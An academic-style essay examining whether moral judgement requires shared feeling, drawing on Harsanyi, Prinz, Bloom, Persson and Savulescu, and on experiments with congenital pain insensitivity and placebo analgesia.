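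Harsanyi's solution starts from an impartial observer who must choose between social arrangements and has an equal chance of being anyone in them. Suppose getting the report would lower Ruth's welfare by 9 units or Joan's by 3, and Paul is the only other person in the office. If Ruth gets it, the observer has a one-in-three chance of losing 9 units, an expected loss of 3. If Joan gets it, the expected loss is 1. The observer therefore gives it to Joan, and in general prefers the arrangement with the highest average welfare.

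This device gives a value for w, because someone who might be anyone has no reason to count one person's welfare for more than another's. But it does so only for people who agree to choose from that position, and the rival can understand the thought experiment without agreeing to be guided by it.

The observer also has to know that the report would lower Ruth's welfare by 9 and Joan's by 3. Harsanyi says the observer learns this through "imaginative empathy", by imagining being each person in turn. Gandjour (2024) explains in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* that this means taking on the person's preferences as well as their circumstances. Otherwise the observer would repeat Paul's mistake of judging Ruth by his own liking for keeping busy.

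An observer may not be able to compare people's welfare in this way. If she takes over all of Ruth's preferences, she learns how Ruth ranks her own options, and if she then takes over all of Joan's, she learns how Joan ranks hers. She still needs a standpoint from which to compare the two rankings. If she uses her own, an observer with a different standpoint might disagree, although Harsanyi assumes that all observers would agree. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, keeps the idea of ranking the lives that different people might lead but finds the appeal to empathetic projection problematic.

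Harsanyi bases comparisons of welfare on what he calls the similarity postulate, the assumption that people react to the same situation in much the same way once we have allowed for differences in taste, upbringing and so on. Alvin Goldman relies on a similar idea in *Simulation and interpersonal utility* (1995), where he claims that ordinary people compare welfare by simulation. Joan imagines having to write the report as Ruth, then as herself, and judges which is worse. Because she uses her own mind for both simulations, the results are on the same scale.

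Goldman also claims that simulation is reliable for this purpose, and *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* (2014) concentrates on that claim, which is the harder one to defend. If Ruth feels everything twice as strongly as Joan does, Joan will still simulate Ruth's feelings at the strength of her own, and she cannot detect the error from the simulation alone. She needs some independent reason to think that she and Ruth are alike.

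Someone who relies on prediction needs the same assumption but can state it openly as a premise, for example that two people with similar nervous systems and similar losses suffer about equally unless there is evidence to the contrary. She could then look for such evidence in how Ruth sleeps or in what Ruth would give up to feel better. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* counts a comparison as empirically meaningful only if the evidence determines the answer. Without the assumption of similarity, neither simulation nor prediction clearly passes this test.

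Simulation has the practical advantage of giving Joan a common scale without any work. But this doesn't show that she must share Ruth's grief, since she can run both simulations calmly. According to Fontaine's *The homeless observer* (2010), Harsanyi's own work moved from empathetic understanding towards the more detached perspective of game theory between the 1950s and the mid-1960s.

### Someone who has never suffered

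Suppose a woman called Nadia has never been in pain or unhappy, but has read everything about suffering and gives the same numbers for Ruth as Joan does. A defender of shared feeling may object that Nadia knows that suffering is bad without grasping how it is bad. Frank Jackson described a scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what red looks like. Perhaps Nadia similarly lacks knowledge of what suffering feels like, which philosophers call knowledge by "acquaintance". If that feeling is what makes suffering bad, she does not fully understand her own verdicts.

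The reply is that a correct verdict requires knowing how much each person stands to gain or lose, but does not require having had the experience oneself. To decide who should write the report, Nadia has to know that writing it would be harder on Ruth than on Joan. A nurse who has never had a kidney stone can still decide to treat a patient who has one before a patient with a sprained wrist, and if she later developed a stone herself, she would have no reason to change the order. Anyone who thinks the experience is necessary for correct verdicts would have to describe two judges who agree about how much everyone stands to gain or lose, but of whom only the one who has had the experience judges correctly. Such a case is hard to construct, because any difference that affected the verdict could be counted as a difference in how much someone stands to gain or lose.

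The nurse knows that kidney stones hurt more than sprains because people who have had both have said so. Nadia depends on such reports for all her estimates of how bad an experience is. This is not a problem when she judges how bad Ruth's loss is, since many people have described losing a parent. She would have more difficulty with a kind of suffering that nobody has described, or with a baby, who cannot describe anything. Joan could start from the worst pain she remembers, while Nadia could only extrapolate from what other people have said about other pains. It is unclear how much worse Nadia would do.

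Even if the objection succeeds, it does not show that judges must share feelings. Joan knows grief because she was miserable when her grandmother died, and she can draw on that when she thinks about Ruth without feeling sad now. If the objection is right, a judge must have suffered at some time, as nearly everyone has. A stricter version might require acquaintance with exactly what Ruth feels, but then Paul would fail as well, since the pang he feels at his desk is much milder than the grief of losing a father.

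Someone can know from experience how bad grief is without wanting to relieve another person's. The rival may have lost his own father last year, and he may expect Ruth to make mistakes this month because he remembers exactly how bad his own grief was. His case is a problem for a bolder defender, who might say that anyone who really knew how bad Ruth's grief was would want to relieve it.

### Feelings as predictions about the body

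The acquaintance argument assumes that people know their own feelings directly and can only infer other people's. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) begins with this intuition, quoting Wittgenstein's line that I "can only believe that someone else is in pain" but know it if I am. Some psychologists and neuroscientists think that we infer our own feelings too. In the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's version, as summarised by Ong and colleagues, a person has a general sense of how pleasant or unpleasant she feels and how aroused her body is. She combines this with what she knows about her situation, and uses her concepts of emotions to label the result as anger or fear.

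Gerrans develops a related view that the brain constantly predicts the body's state in order to regulate it. It has to prepare for damage or exertion, so it builds a model of the body to interpret incoming signals. A person learns from a feeling what those signals mean for her. The same bodily arousal may feel like exhilaration, anxiety or part of a fit of anger, depending on the context. The neuroscientist Anil Seth also explains emotions as the brain's best guesses about the causes of signals from inside the body.

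Suppose Paul has had three cups of coffee and his heart is beating fast when he looks at Ruth. On these views, his brain may interpret his racing heart as worry about her, and he will then feel worried. In a different context, he might have felt excited about the weekend instead. His worry would therefore depend on inference as much as Joan's conclusion does, and it could be wrong in similar ways.

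If so, feeling and inference are not opposites. This helps sentimentalists explain how reflection can correct our feelings, as Hume and Smith thought it could. But it also takes some authority away from shared feeling, because Paul can no longer claim to have direct evidence while Joan has only a theory.

The two routes still differ in what the inferences are about. Paul's brain is interpreting and regulating his own body, and he needs a further step to conclude anything about Ruth. Joan's inference is about Ruth, and it need not change Joan's heartbeat. Houlihan's model predicts envy but has no body to regulate. So even if feelings are predictions, predicting a feeling does not necessarily mean having it.

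Gerrans's main evidence comes from pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow damage to the back of the insula. Patients say they are in pain, often intense, but it does not distress them and they do nothing to avoid it. In one group of six patients, none pulled away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body, and five did not react to verbal threats either. Researchers link distress mainly to the front of the insula, which counts against an older explanation that these patients have lost the part of the brain that makes pain distressing and kept the part that senses it. Gerrans argues that the back of the insula combines signals from the body into a sense of being an embodied self. If that sense fails, a patient can register pain without it mattering to her. This fits some patients' reports that the pain seems not to belong to them, but the condition is so rare that the theory rests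 on very few cases.

Whatever the right explanation, these patients can still report how strong their own pain is, but they give it almost no weight and have no wish to stop it. A defender of acquaintance can answer that they feel only the sensation and not the distress, and that the distress is what makes pain bad. But someone who feels the distress wants her own pain to stop, and she would need a further reason to want Ruth's to stop.

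## Emotion without empathy, and the case against judging by shared feeling

Sentimentalists think the reason to want Ruth's pain to stop comes from an emotion, but it need not be an emotion that Ruth has. Suppose the manager knows that Ruth's father has died and gives her the report anyway. Ruth is too sad to be angry with anyone, but Joan, who feels none of Ruth's sadness, is furious with him. If Joan's disapproval consists in her fury, then moral judgement requires feeling but not shared feeling.

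Jesse Prinz defends this middle position in *Against Empathy* (2011). He agrees with Hume that to judge an act wrong is to feel disapproval of it, but he denies that disapproval depends on empathy, which he defines as feeling an emotion that we think another person has.

### Anger in place of shared pain

Prinz begins by comparing the emotions involved. If you rob someone, your victim may feel vulnerable and desperate. An onlooker may share those feelings, but if she blames you, she feels angry with you. Approval shows a similar mismatch. If you help a stranger, he feels grateful and you may feel pity, but I feel admiration, which neither of you feels.

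The victim may also be angry, and the onlooker may have caught his anger. Prinz answers that a pickpocket's victim may not have noticed the theft, and that a sniper's victim may die before he can get angry. If the victim is angry, his anger is already a form of disapproval, so sharing it cannot be how disapproval first arises.

Smith would have rejected this, because his spectator can resent an injury on behalf of someone who feels no resentment. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, counts such responses as broadly empathic. In his example, you believe your partner spent last night gambling with me, but I know he was cheating on you. I imagine being in your place and knowing the truth, and I become angry with him, although you are content. Prinz's definition excludes my anger because I am not feeling what I take you to feel. Kauppinen admits that their disagreement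 is partly about the meaning of the word "empathy".

Prinz also argues that shared feeling is often not even a cause of disapproval. If someone steals from me, I am outraged, but it makes little sense to say I empathise with myself. I can condemn the emperor Nero without thinking about any of the people he harmed, who are too many and too distant to imagine. Tax evasion has victims in some sense, but nobody can identify them. People also condemn some acts that seem to have no victim. When Jonathan Haidt and colleagues described consensual incest between adult siblings, many participants disapproved but did not consistently appeal to anyone's suffering.

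The victimless cases are less clear than they look, because people may believe there is a victim. Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011) report in *When sentimental rules collide* that, in an earlier study of theirs, students' beliefs about harm predicted whether they treated sibling incest and spitting at the dinner table as moral matters, but their disgust did not. Kauppinen in any case claims only to explain judgements about what people owe one another. For cases with many victims, he relies on Smith's general rules, which we can apply even when we cannot respond to each person.

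Prinz says my anger at someone who steals from me is moral only if I would also disapprove of the thief stealing from someone else. He thinks this supports his own view. When I generalise from my own loss, I classify what happened as stealing, and that is enough to make me angry without picturing any other victims.

Prinz argues that we learn this response as children. When a girl hits another child, her parents may shout at her, send her to her room or seem to withdraw their love. She feels afraid, sad or ashamed, and comes to associate these feelings with hitting. She also copies her parents' anger and later directs it at other people who hit. She may stop thinking about the child she hurt as soon as the punishment begins. By the time she is an adult, classing an act as theft or torture is enough to make her angry, and expecting to feel guilty discourages her from committing such acts herself.

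This works best for acts that have a name. Giving a long report to someone recently bereaved has no name, and few parents teach their children to be outraged by it. Prinz concedes that empathy sometimes helps us notice wrongs outside the familiar categories, as when a remark in conversation hurts someone's feelings. *Empathy and Its Role in Morality* (2015) makes the stronger claim that empathy is sometimes necessary for identifying the right action. Prinz replies that the person we hurt could tell us. Joan cannot rely on what Ruth tells her, because Ruth says she is fine. But Joan can still infer that Ruth is suffering, and then be angry with anyone who makes it worse.

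It is harder to show that Joan's anger is her judgement and not a result of it. In *Emotion and moral judgment*, Avramova and Inbar (2013) found ample evidence that emotions accompany moral judgements and some evidence that they make judgements harsher, but very little evidence that an emotion can make people condemn an act they would otherwise consider morally neutral. In an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, participants watched a man beat up a teenager and then judged unrelated cases in which carelessness had harmed someone. Those who were angrier about the beating recommended harsher punishments in the other cases, but only if they believed the attacker had gone unpunished.

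Prinz could say that anger left over from a video is not about the careless people and so is not a judgement of them. But then these experiments cannot confirm his theory either. They fit equally well with the view that Joan first concludes the manager acted wrongly and then becomes angry.

### Rules that feelings support

Shaun Nichols does not think Joan has to be angry at the time. In *Norms with feeling* (2002), he proposed that moral judgement draws on rules people have learned and on emotional reactions they would have even without the rules. Joan knows from the rules alone that using the wrong font is not allowed, but it upsets nobody. A flood upsets people without breaking a rule. Hitting someone breaks a rule and upsets people, and Nichols thinks this is why people regard it as morally wrong and not merely against the rules.

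The emotion supporting rules against harm may well be distress at another's suffering, which could include distress caught from the victim. But Nichols's theory does not require this, and his own experiment was about disgust. As Royzman and colleagues describe it, participants considered a dinner guest who spits into a napkin. Those who were easily disgusted were more likely than others to treat this as wrong whatever an authority says. They treated a rule of etiquette much like a moral rule, even though their disgust was not a copy of anyone else's feeling.

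Royzman and colleagues tested what happens when two such rules conflict. If feeling gives rules their moral weight, people should tend to follow the rule they feel more strongly about. The researchers wrote stories in which the taboo on incest, which disgust supports, conflicted with the duty to save a sibling from death or paralysis, which sympathy supports. Nichols's account seems to imply that easily disgusted participants will uphold the taboo and sympathetic ones will set it aside. In three studies, participants' feelings predicted their verdicts less well than did their views about how bad the consequences of each choice would be.

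This suggests that people who face a hard choice do something like Joan's calculation about whether to ring Ruth. The result is a less direct test of Nichols's view, because he had not discussed conflicts between rules. Feeling might make both rules moral without determining which one people follow when the two conflict. The result also does not explain why the participants cared about harm to the sibling.

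### Where the rules came from

If people learn their rules from others, we still need to explain why their culture has these rules and not different ones. Nichols argues that emotions help some rules survive. In *On the Genealogy of Norms*, Nichols (2002) looked at sixteenth-century rules of etiquette and found that those forbidding disgusting acts had survived more often than the rest. In *Sentimental Rules*, Nichols (2004) argues that rules against harming others have a similar advantage because harm upsets us.

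Kauppinen objects that this explains why norms last but not how they began. He finds it hard to believe that people started with many random rules and gradually lost the ones that stirred no emotion in them. People also sometimes condemn what their culture has taught them to accept. In his view, moral norms began with regulated empathy.

He adds that distress is less contagious at a distance, yet we do not adopt a rule that harming distant people for our own gain is less bad. Nichols might answer that a rule learned from harm nearby need not mention distance. A child who learns "don't hurt people" from an incident in the playground has learned a rule that also covers people abroad. But this does not explain how anyone first came to count foreigners among the "people" it covers, when many societies did not.

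Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, point out a related difficulty for Prinz's theory. Parents can teach children to be outraged by theft, but also by people who work on Sundays. To say which of these lessons is a mistake, we have to ask whether the act harms anyone or makes anyone unjustly worse off. Persson and Savulescu think that such harm will not make us indignant unless we care about those harmed, and that we are unlikely to care about them if we have never empathised with them.

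The first part of this argument is stronger than the last. Asking whether Sunday work harms anyone does return attention to the people affected, whom Prinz wanted to leave out for the sake of impartiality. But the question requires an estimate of their welfare and some concern for them, and whether that concern has to begin with empathy is the point in dispute.

### The spotlight

The psychologist Paul Bloom, whose 2016 book is also called *Against Empathy*, focuses more on whether moral judgement is better without shared feeling than on whether it needs it. He recommends "rational compassion", caring about people without feeling what they feel and using reason to decide how to help them. In passages that Persson and Savulescu quote, he compares empathy to a spotlight that falls on particular people who are here now and leaves everyone else in the dark, and he says that empathy favours "the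 one over the many".

Suppose the office can give two weeks of extra leave. Paul, who sits opposite Ruth, would give her all of it. Three people at a branch he has never visited have also lost a parent this month, and one of them has young children to look after. Paul knows about their losses but doesn't share their grief. Bloom would have him set aside his feeling for Ruth and ask who needs the leave most.

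An experiment by Batson and colleagues in 1995 is the usual evidence that empathy can make people unfair. Participants read about a patient waiting for treatment and could move her up the list ahead of anonymous people in greater need. Most declined if the researchers had not encouraged them to empathise with her. Persson and Savulescu report that those who had been encouraged overwhelmingly chose to move her up.

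The experiment recorded a choice, and participants could have moved the patient up while thinking it unfair. It also fits Bloom's argument poorly, because Batson usually studies concern rather than shared feeling, and the subtitle of the 1995 paper describes a conflict between "compassion and justice". If compassion made participants unfair, Bloom cannot simply recommend compassion as the remedy.

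Prinz cites a 2009 brain-imaging study by Xu and colleagues as evidence of bias towards one's own group. White and Chinese participants both responded more strongly to the pain of people from their own group. This fits Hume's observation that resemblance strengthens sympathy, an effect he thought we correct for when we judge. But a weaker brain response does not show that participants thought the other group's pain was milder or mattered less.

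Prinz also mentions mock trials in which jurors recommended harsher sentences when victims were visibly upset, and lighter ones when defendants showed regret. He suspects that the jurors' empathy caused this, and objects that a display of feeling may reflect how expressive someone is more than what happened. But a juror who felt nothing could make the same mistake by treating tears as a measure of harm. Someone who relies on prediction avoids this mistake only if she knows, as Joan does with "I'm fine", that people differ in how much they show.

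The evidence about numbers is weaker. Prinz relies on a 2007 paper by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic for the claim that people feel little compassion for large groups of victims, and on another by Slovic for the claim that two identifiable victims arouse less empathy than one. A later attempt to replicate the study by Small and colleagues failed. Nobody can share the feelings of a million people one by one, but that doesn't show how far people's judgements or donations ignore numbers. The 2007 finding, as Prinz describes it, is also about compassion.

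Prinz adds that empathy is a weak motive, which leads people to help only when helping requires little sacrifice. Persson and Savulescu find this hard to reconcile with the complaint that empathy makes people favour a patient unfairly. The two claims are compatible, though, because participants sacrifice nothing by moving someone up a list in a story. A better objection is that, in other experiments by Batson, some participants who had been led to empathise were willing to take electric shocks themselves rather than watch a peer receive them. Prinz suggests that they expected to feel guilty if they refused and pleased with themselves if they agreed. He acknowledges Batson's evidence that neither expectation alone explains the results, but thinks the two together might.

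### Correcting a bias or discarding its source

Persson and Savulescu accept that empathy is biased and responds poorly to numbers, but they would rather reform it than remove it. They define it as imagining being another person and feeling as that person does. When you see someone hit his thumb with a hammer, you may vividly imagine his pain without feeling any in your own thumb. People often do this automatically, but they can also do it deliberately, so they can direct empathy to where they reason that it is lacking.

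Persson and Savulescu begin with a case that involves only one person. If you hear that you will be in acute pain this afternoon, you imagine it at once and are frightened. If the pain is due next year, you hardly imagine it. But you know it will be just as bad, so you can make yourself picture it, and may then try harder to avoid it. A smoker could do this with lung cancer. It would be foolish to stop imagining your future pain altogether because you imagine the distant future too faintly.

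Persson and Savulescu propose doing the same for other people. Suppose I feel little for a man because he is dirty. On reflection, I see that dirt does not make his suffering matter less. The little concern I already have for him motivates me to make the effort to imagine what it is like to be him, which makes me more concerned. With a large group, I can imagine the suffering of one arbitrary member and remind myself that everyone else's is just as real. They expect such corrections to reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

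Kauppinen describes an experiment by Eran Halperin and colleagues that might seem to support this. They showed Israeli participants slides designed to make them angry with Palestinians, and asked some of them to respond like scientists, in a cold and detached way. These participants reported less anger and more support for conciliatory policies. In a follow-up experiment about the Palestinian bid for United Nations membership, the effect lasted five months.

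Kauppinen takes this as evidence that people can regulate biased empathy, plausibly assuming that participants were angry on behalf of Israeli victims. But the researchers had asked participants to be detached, not to imagine what it is like to be Palestinian. The results therefore fit Bloom's advice at least as well as Persson and Savulescu's. Kauppinen himself thinks it less likely that the instructions increased empathy for the other side, and notes that the researchers didn't ask participants for a moral evaluation.

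Prinz doubts that empathy can be reformed much, because he thinks it is biased by nature. He suggests that its function is to align the feelings of two people who are close, and he compares using it for strangers to riding a bicycle across the ocean. He thinks anger and guilt are better suited to distant cases because they respond to kinds of act. He suspects that anger is biased mainly because empathy has influenced it.

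But anger has biases of its own. Persson and Savulescu mention people who are furious with an opponent who has beaten them fairly, and this anger has nothing to do with empathy for a victim. Anger is also useless where nobody has done wrong. No one is to blame for an earthquake or for the death of Ruth's father, so outrage gives Joan no reason to ring Ruth that evening.

Whether to correct a biased guide or discard it depends partly on what it is for. If bathroom scales always read two kilos too high, their owner can subtract two. But if the error varies with who is standing on them, she needs other scales to measure it, and might as well use those instead. Paul's pang, as a measure of welfare, has an error that varies in this way. To know how far it underrates the people at the other branch, he needs independent information about how they are doing, and once he has that, the pang adds little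 to his estimate.

The pang is harder to replace as a source of motivation. Persson and Savulescu grant that Bloom may be right that fair policies are "best devised without empathy", but doubt that people would follow those policies without it. People can easily see that a small pain today is better than a much larger one next week, yet still find it hard to choose the small pain. They concede much of Bloom's case about judgement and defend empathy mainly as something that moves people to act. *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) similarly replies to Prinz that moral competence involves more than moral judgement.

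### Whether compassion is an affective route

Bloom's rational compassion and the predictive route both replace shared feeling with reasoning about people's welfare, but Bloom does not think prediction is enough. He points out that con men and torturers are often good at working out what others feel. Like the rival who wants Ruth's job, they lack the compassion that would make other people's welfare matter to them.

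Compassion that doesn't involve sharing the other person's feeling is therefore still an affective route, provided it is a feeling and not just a policy. Persson and Savulescu describe compassion as feeling sad because someone else is having a hard time, but they treat concern as a desire, which someone could have while feeling calm. Prinz regards concern as a feeling close to worry. If a drug addict has just taken another dose and is euphoric, sharing her feeling would make us happy, but concern makes us worry about her.

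Prinz prefers concern to empathy because concern does not depend on similarity or closeness and can extend to groups. Batson's experiment with Kayla supports his point about similarity, but participants felt more for a puppy than for a fellow student, which is hardly the impartial concern Prinz has in mind.

He also denies that concern is the basis of moral disapproval. We often feel concern because we already think that someone has been wronged, and we feel it after natural disasters, when we disapprove of nobody. So concern and disapproval can occur separately, but concern may still contribute to some judgements. Joan may be concerned for Ruth before anyone mentions the report, and her concern may lead her to judge that giving it to Ruth would be wrong.

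It is less clear whether people could have compassion without ever having shared a feeling. Persson and Savulescu argue that compassion, like empathy, favours people who are near or familiar and single victims, and that the obvious explanation is that empathy produces compassion. Another possible explanation is that people notice those near them, and noticing leads to both empathy and compassion. The two would then have the same biases even if neither caused the other.

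Persson and Savulescu also consider someone who grabs a pedestrian about to step in front of a bus. She has no time to empathise, but she may have acquired the habit of helping by empathising with people in the past. Meditation does not clearly show that people can become compassionate without having empathised first. A Buddhist scholar whom Bloom quotes says that training helps people move quickly from feeling others' distress to acting with compassion, which implies that they still feel the distress first. Bloom himself says that if he were genetically engineering a child, he would be wary of removing its empathy, though he would make sure that reason could override it.

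## Whether people can judge pain they do not feel

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, are born unable to feel physical pain because the nerve fibres that normally carry pain signals do not work properly. They can still feel touch, and their thinking is unaffected. If people can only know another's pain by reproducing it in themselves, these patients should be unable to tell when someone is in pain, even with a lifetime to learn its outward signs.

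They also partly resemble Nadia, who had only read about suffering. But they have been bereaved, frightened and rejected like anyone else, so physical pain is the only kind of suffering they have not felt.

### Drills, grimaces and falls

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Danziger, Prkachin and Willer studied 12 of these patients. According to The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), the researchers pricked, pinched and pressed the patients' limbs and faces, and applied temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius. None of them grimaced, pulled away or felt any discomfort.

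The patients and a larger control group then judged other people's pain in three ways. They read descriptions of situations, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or being bitten by a mosquito, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt. The patients' ratings of other people's pain did not differ from the controls'. Both groups also looked at faces, and the patients were about as ready as the controls to infer pain from an expression. Finally, they all watched video clips of accidents, in which a skateboarder fell on his back, a boxer badly strained an ankle and a gymnast fell from a bar. The clips didn't show the injured people's faces and had no cries. The patients rated the pain in these clips lower than the controls did, differed more from one another in their ratings, and found the clips less upsetting.

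The results for descriptions and faces are strong evidence against the claim that people must be able to feel pain to recognise it. Someone who has never had toothache has still heard other people talk about the dentist all her life, and she can learn what a grimace means, just as Joan learned what an untouched lunch means.

The clips are better evidence for the other side. They had no face or description to judge from, but the controls could still draw on memories of how much their own falls had hurt, which the patients lacked. This may mean only that the patients had less information. Most people learn from their own accidents how much more it hurts to land on a hip than on a hand, and they seldom explain this to others. If the patients only lacked information, teaching should help. Researchers could tell patients after each clip how much the fall had hurt, and see whether their ratings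 of new clips moved closer to other people's. In any case, a control who remembers a fall can judge the gymnast's pain without feeling pain while watching.

No one knew how much the boxer's ankle hurt, so the patients' ratings could only be compared with the controls'. Danziger and colleagues conclude that the patients may greatly underestimate pain when emotional cues are missing. This is plausible, because the controls could draw on their own experience of pain, but the experiment shows only that the patients gave lower ratings, not that their ratings were less accurate.

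The patients also completed a questionnaire on emotional empathy, which is roughly how strongly a person tends to feel what others feel. Their average score was about the same as the controls'. Patients with higher scores attributed more pain to others, whether they were judging faces or falls, but the controls showed no such link. Danziger and colleagues think that a patient with enough empathy can make up for never having felt pain.

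It is less clear how empathy would do this. These patients cannot share the gymnast's pain, though they might share his fright. Or a patient who is easily moved by others may have spent more of her life asking them what injuries feel like, and may now use their answers. Her feeling for others would then have motivated her to learn, but she would estimate the pain by inference. Also, with only 12 patients, a correlation has to be above about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and one or two unusual people can change it a lot.

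### Brain responses to a pain never felt

In 2009, Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned 13 patients with the condition and 13 healthy controls. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that both groups saw body parts being injured and faces in pain. The patients responded normally in the anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, where some of the same areas are active when people feel pain and when they see others in pain. The researchers had expected the patients to respond less in these regions, and Danziger told Science News that they had expected "a huge difference between the two groups" (*I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*).

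This makes the overlap in healthy people harder to interpret. The patients had never felt pain, so activity in these regions does not have to be a copy of pain. Danziger's team suggest that it reflects how emotionally unpleasant the sight is. These regions also respond to grief and social exclusion, and the patients may have drawn on experiences of that kind.

The two groups did differ in other responses. The controls showed more bodily arousal when their insula and cingulate were more active, but the patients did not. Among the patients only, higher empathy scores went with stronger responses in midline brain regions that people use to take another's perspective. RISC's *Can we share a pain we never felt?* (2009), the summary of a talk on the study, adds that these were prefrontal regions when the patients saw injured body parts and the posterior cingulate when they saw faces. Danziger described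 the patients' empathy as "far from automatic", and they seem to have made some effort to imagine what most people respond to immediately.

Participants were told to imagine how the person in the picture felt, according to the paper, as quoted in ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009). So the scans don't show how the patients would respond without that instruction. They also don't rule out mirroring elsewhere in the brain. Danziger thought the amygdala, a region important for emotion, might contain a mirroring system for pain, but the team couldn't measure it because of interference from nearby bone.

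People born without a limb are in a similar position when they see that limb injured in someone else. Gerrans reports that the sight distresses them and activates their anterior insula, and he quotes a review that attributes their understanding of that person's pain to inference. He adds that thinking about someone's painful experience can be enough to cause distress. Hume described the same order, with the thought coming before the feeling.

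Most people sometimes have to judge a kind of pain they have never felt. The pain researcher Marco Loggia, commenting on the 2009 study, asked how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how anyone can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail. He suspects that people in these cases rely on the same midline brain regions as Danziger's patients.

A defender of shared feeling can reply that the patients are too unusual to support conclusions about anyone else. Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, suggest that the patients' brains may have developed differently, and that deliberate perspective-taking may have activated their insula and cingulate. Healthy people might still depend on resonance. Studying adults who lose sensation later in life would not settle this either. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic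 Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025) found lower scores for perspective-taking and concern in people with complete spinal cord lesions, but chronic pain may have contributed. A more direct test is to reduce healthy people's pain for an hour and see whether their response to other people's pain changes too.

### Reducing the observer's own pain

In 2015, Markus Rütgen and colleagues gave participants a placebo, an inactive pill that they took for a strong painkiller. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) summarise the results in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*. Compared with people who had taken no pill, the placebo group felt less pain from electric shocks. They also rated another person's pain lower, found it less unpleasant to witness, and showed less activity in the left anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex. Rütgen's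 team then gave some participants naltrexone, which blocks the receptors through which the body's own opioids relieve pain. The drug blocked the placebo's effects on both their own pain and their empathy.

So lowering one's own pain can lower one's estimate of someone else's, as simulation theory predicts. But participants may have reached the lower estimate by a bad inference. A woman who thinks "that barely hurt" may conclude that the same shock barely hurts the other person, without feeling anything for him. Participants believed they had taken a painkiller and the other person had not, so they should have corrected for the difference. Goldman's simulator makes the same mistake when she lets her own dislike of a mug affect her prediction about Ruth.

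The placebo may also have done more than relieve pain. *The Anatomy of Suffering* points out that placebo painkillers affect stress and anxiety as well, and a calmer person might react less to anything unpleasant. In a later experiment by Rütgen's group, the placebo also made unpleasant touch less unpleasant, both to feel and to witness, but naltrexone undid only the effects on pain. The placebo therefore seems to have had both a general effect and one specific to pain, which partly answers the objection.

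Seeing another person in pain can also affect one's own pain. Riečanský and Lamm describe an experiment in which watching an actor receive painful heat made people's own heat pain more intense and more unpleasant, especially if they felt well disposed towards him. This is consistent with a shared mechanism for feeling pain and observing it, but it doesn't show that the observers used their own pain to infer his.

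Hartmann and colleagues asked whether shared feeling is specific to a part of the body. They put a placebo gel on participants' right hands and a "control" gel on their left, and secretly gave the right hand weaker shocks at first so that the placebo would seem to work. They dropped 20 of their 78 recruits because the placebo had failed and 13 for other reasons, leaving 45. On a scale from 0 to 8, these participants rated later shocks to the right hand at 3.64 and shocks to the left at 5.26. They then looked at pictures of people hurting one hand or the other in everyday accidents. If observers use their own right hand as a model of someone else's, injuries to the right hand should have seemed less painful than injuries to the left.

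The gel did not specifically affect ratings of right hands. Participants rated the pain in painful pictures higher than in harmless ones by 5.42 points for right hands and 5.38 for left hands. Their ratings of their own unpleasantness differed by 3.80 points for right hands and 3.67 for left hands. The team calculated that the pain ratings were about 8 times as likely, and the unpleasantness ratings about 14 times as likely, if the gel had no effect specific to the right hand than if it had one.

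This is good evidence against hand-by-hand sharing, but it doesn't show whether the gel reduced empathy overall, because everyone in the scanner had received it. Hartmann and colleagues therefore compared their participants with 38 people who had rated the same pictures without any gel. The gel group found the pictures less unpleasant but gave similar estimates of the pain. The team had not planned this comparison, and the people without gel had rated the pictures online and were almost seven years older on average. The gel group also found the harmless pictures less unpleasant, and reactions to those pictures have little to do with sharing pain.

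Other researchers have found signs that the sensory side of pain plays some part. In *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested a fake magnetic device on 24 people, chosen from 48 because they responded to placebos. When the device was supposedly on, pictures of needles piercing hands and feet produced less activity in the posterior insula, a region that processes the sensory side of pain. But the researchers had told participants that the device would reduce their feelings at the sight of others in pain, so they may have responded less because they expected to.

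Hartmann and colleagues also describe experiments in which researchers applied magnetic pulses to people's brains while they watched a needle enter someone's hand. The pulses make the observer's muscles twitch, and the twitch was weaker in the muscle that matched the one they saw pierced. This change correlated with how observers rated the sensory qualities of the pain. But researchers used the pulses only to measure the observer's bodily reaction, so the experiments cannot show that the observer needed that reaction to judge the pain. Bolognini's experiment did disrupt part of the brain, but it concerned touch rather than pain.

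Hypnosis can also reduce pain. Braboszcz and colleagues hypnotised 20 people to make their right hands less sensitive, and used the data from 17. Under hypnosis, heat had to be on average 1.3 degrees hotter before participants called it painful. Pictures of hands undergoing painful surgery normally activated the amygdala and the anterior insula, among other regions, but this response disappeared under hypnosis. The insula still responded to rare pictures of other body parts, so hypnosis had not dulled every response. But the researchers could not collect ratings in the scanner, and participants' only task was to press a button when they saw a left hand, so they may still have known that the surgery was painful even when their insula did not respond to it.

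Real painkillers seem to have similar effects to placebos. Another research group found that paracetamol reduced people's empathy for pain, which Hartmann and colleagues count as an independent replication of Rütgen's findings on ratings. They add that paracetamol also reduces empathy for positive feelings. If so, it may dull emotional reactions in general, since reducing people's own pain would not obviously make it harder for them to share someone's joy.

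### Naltrexone without a placebo

People's expectations could have produced much of the effect in all these experiments, except perhaps the one with paracetamol. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) tried to remove the influence of expectations by giving people a drug without telling them what it was. Participants took naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another, at least a week apart, and were told that both pills would improve the brain scans. The researchers tested 42 people but analysed data from only 35, because the machine that delivered the shocks failed for the other seven.

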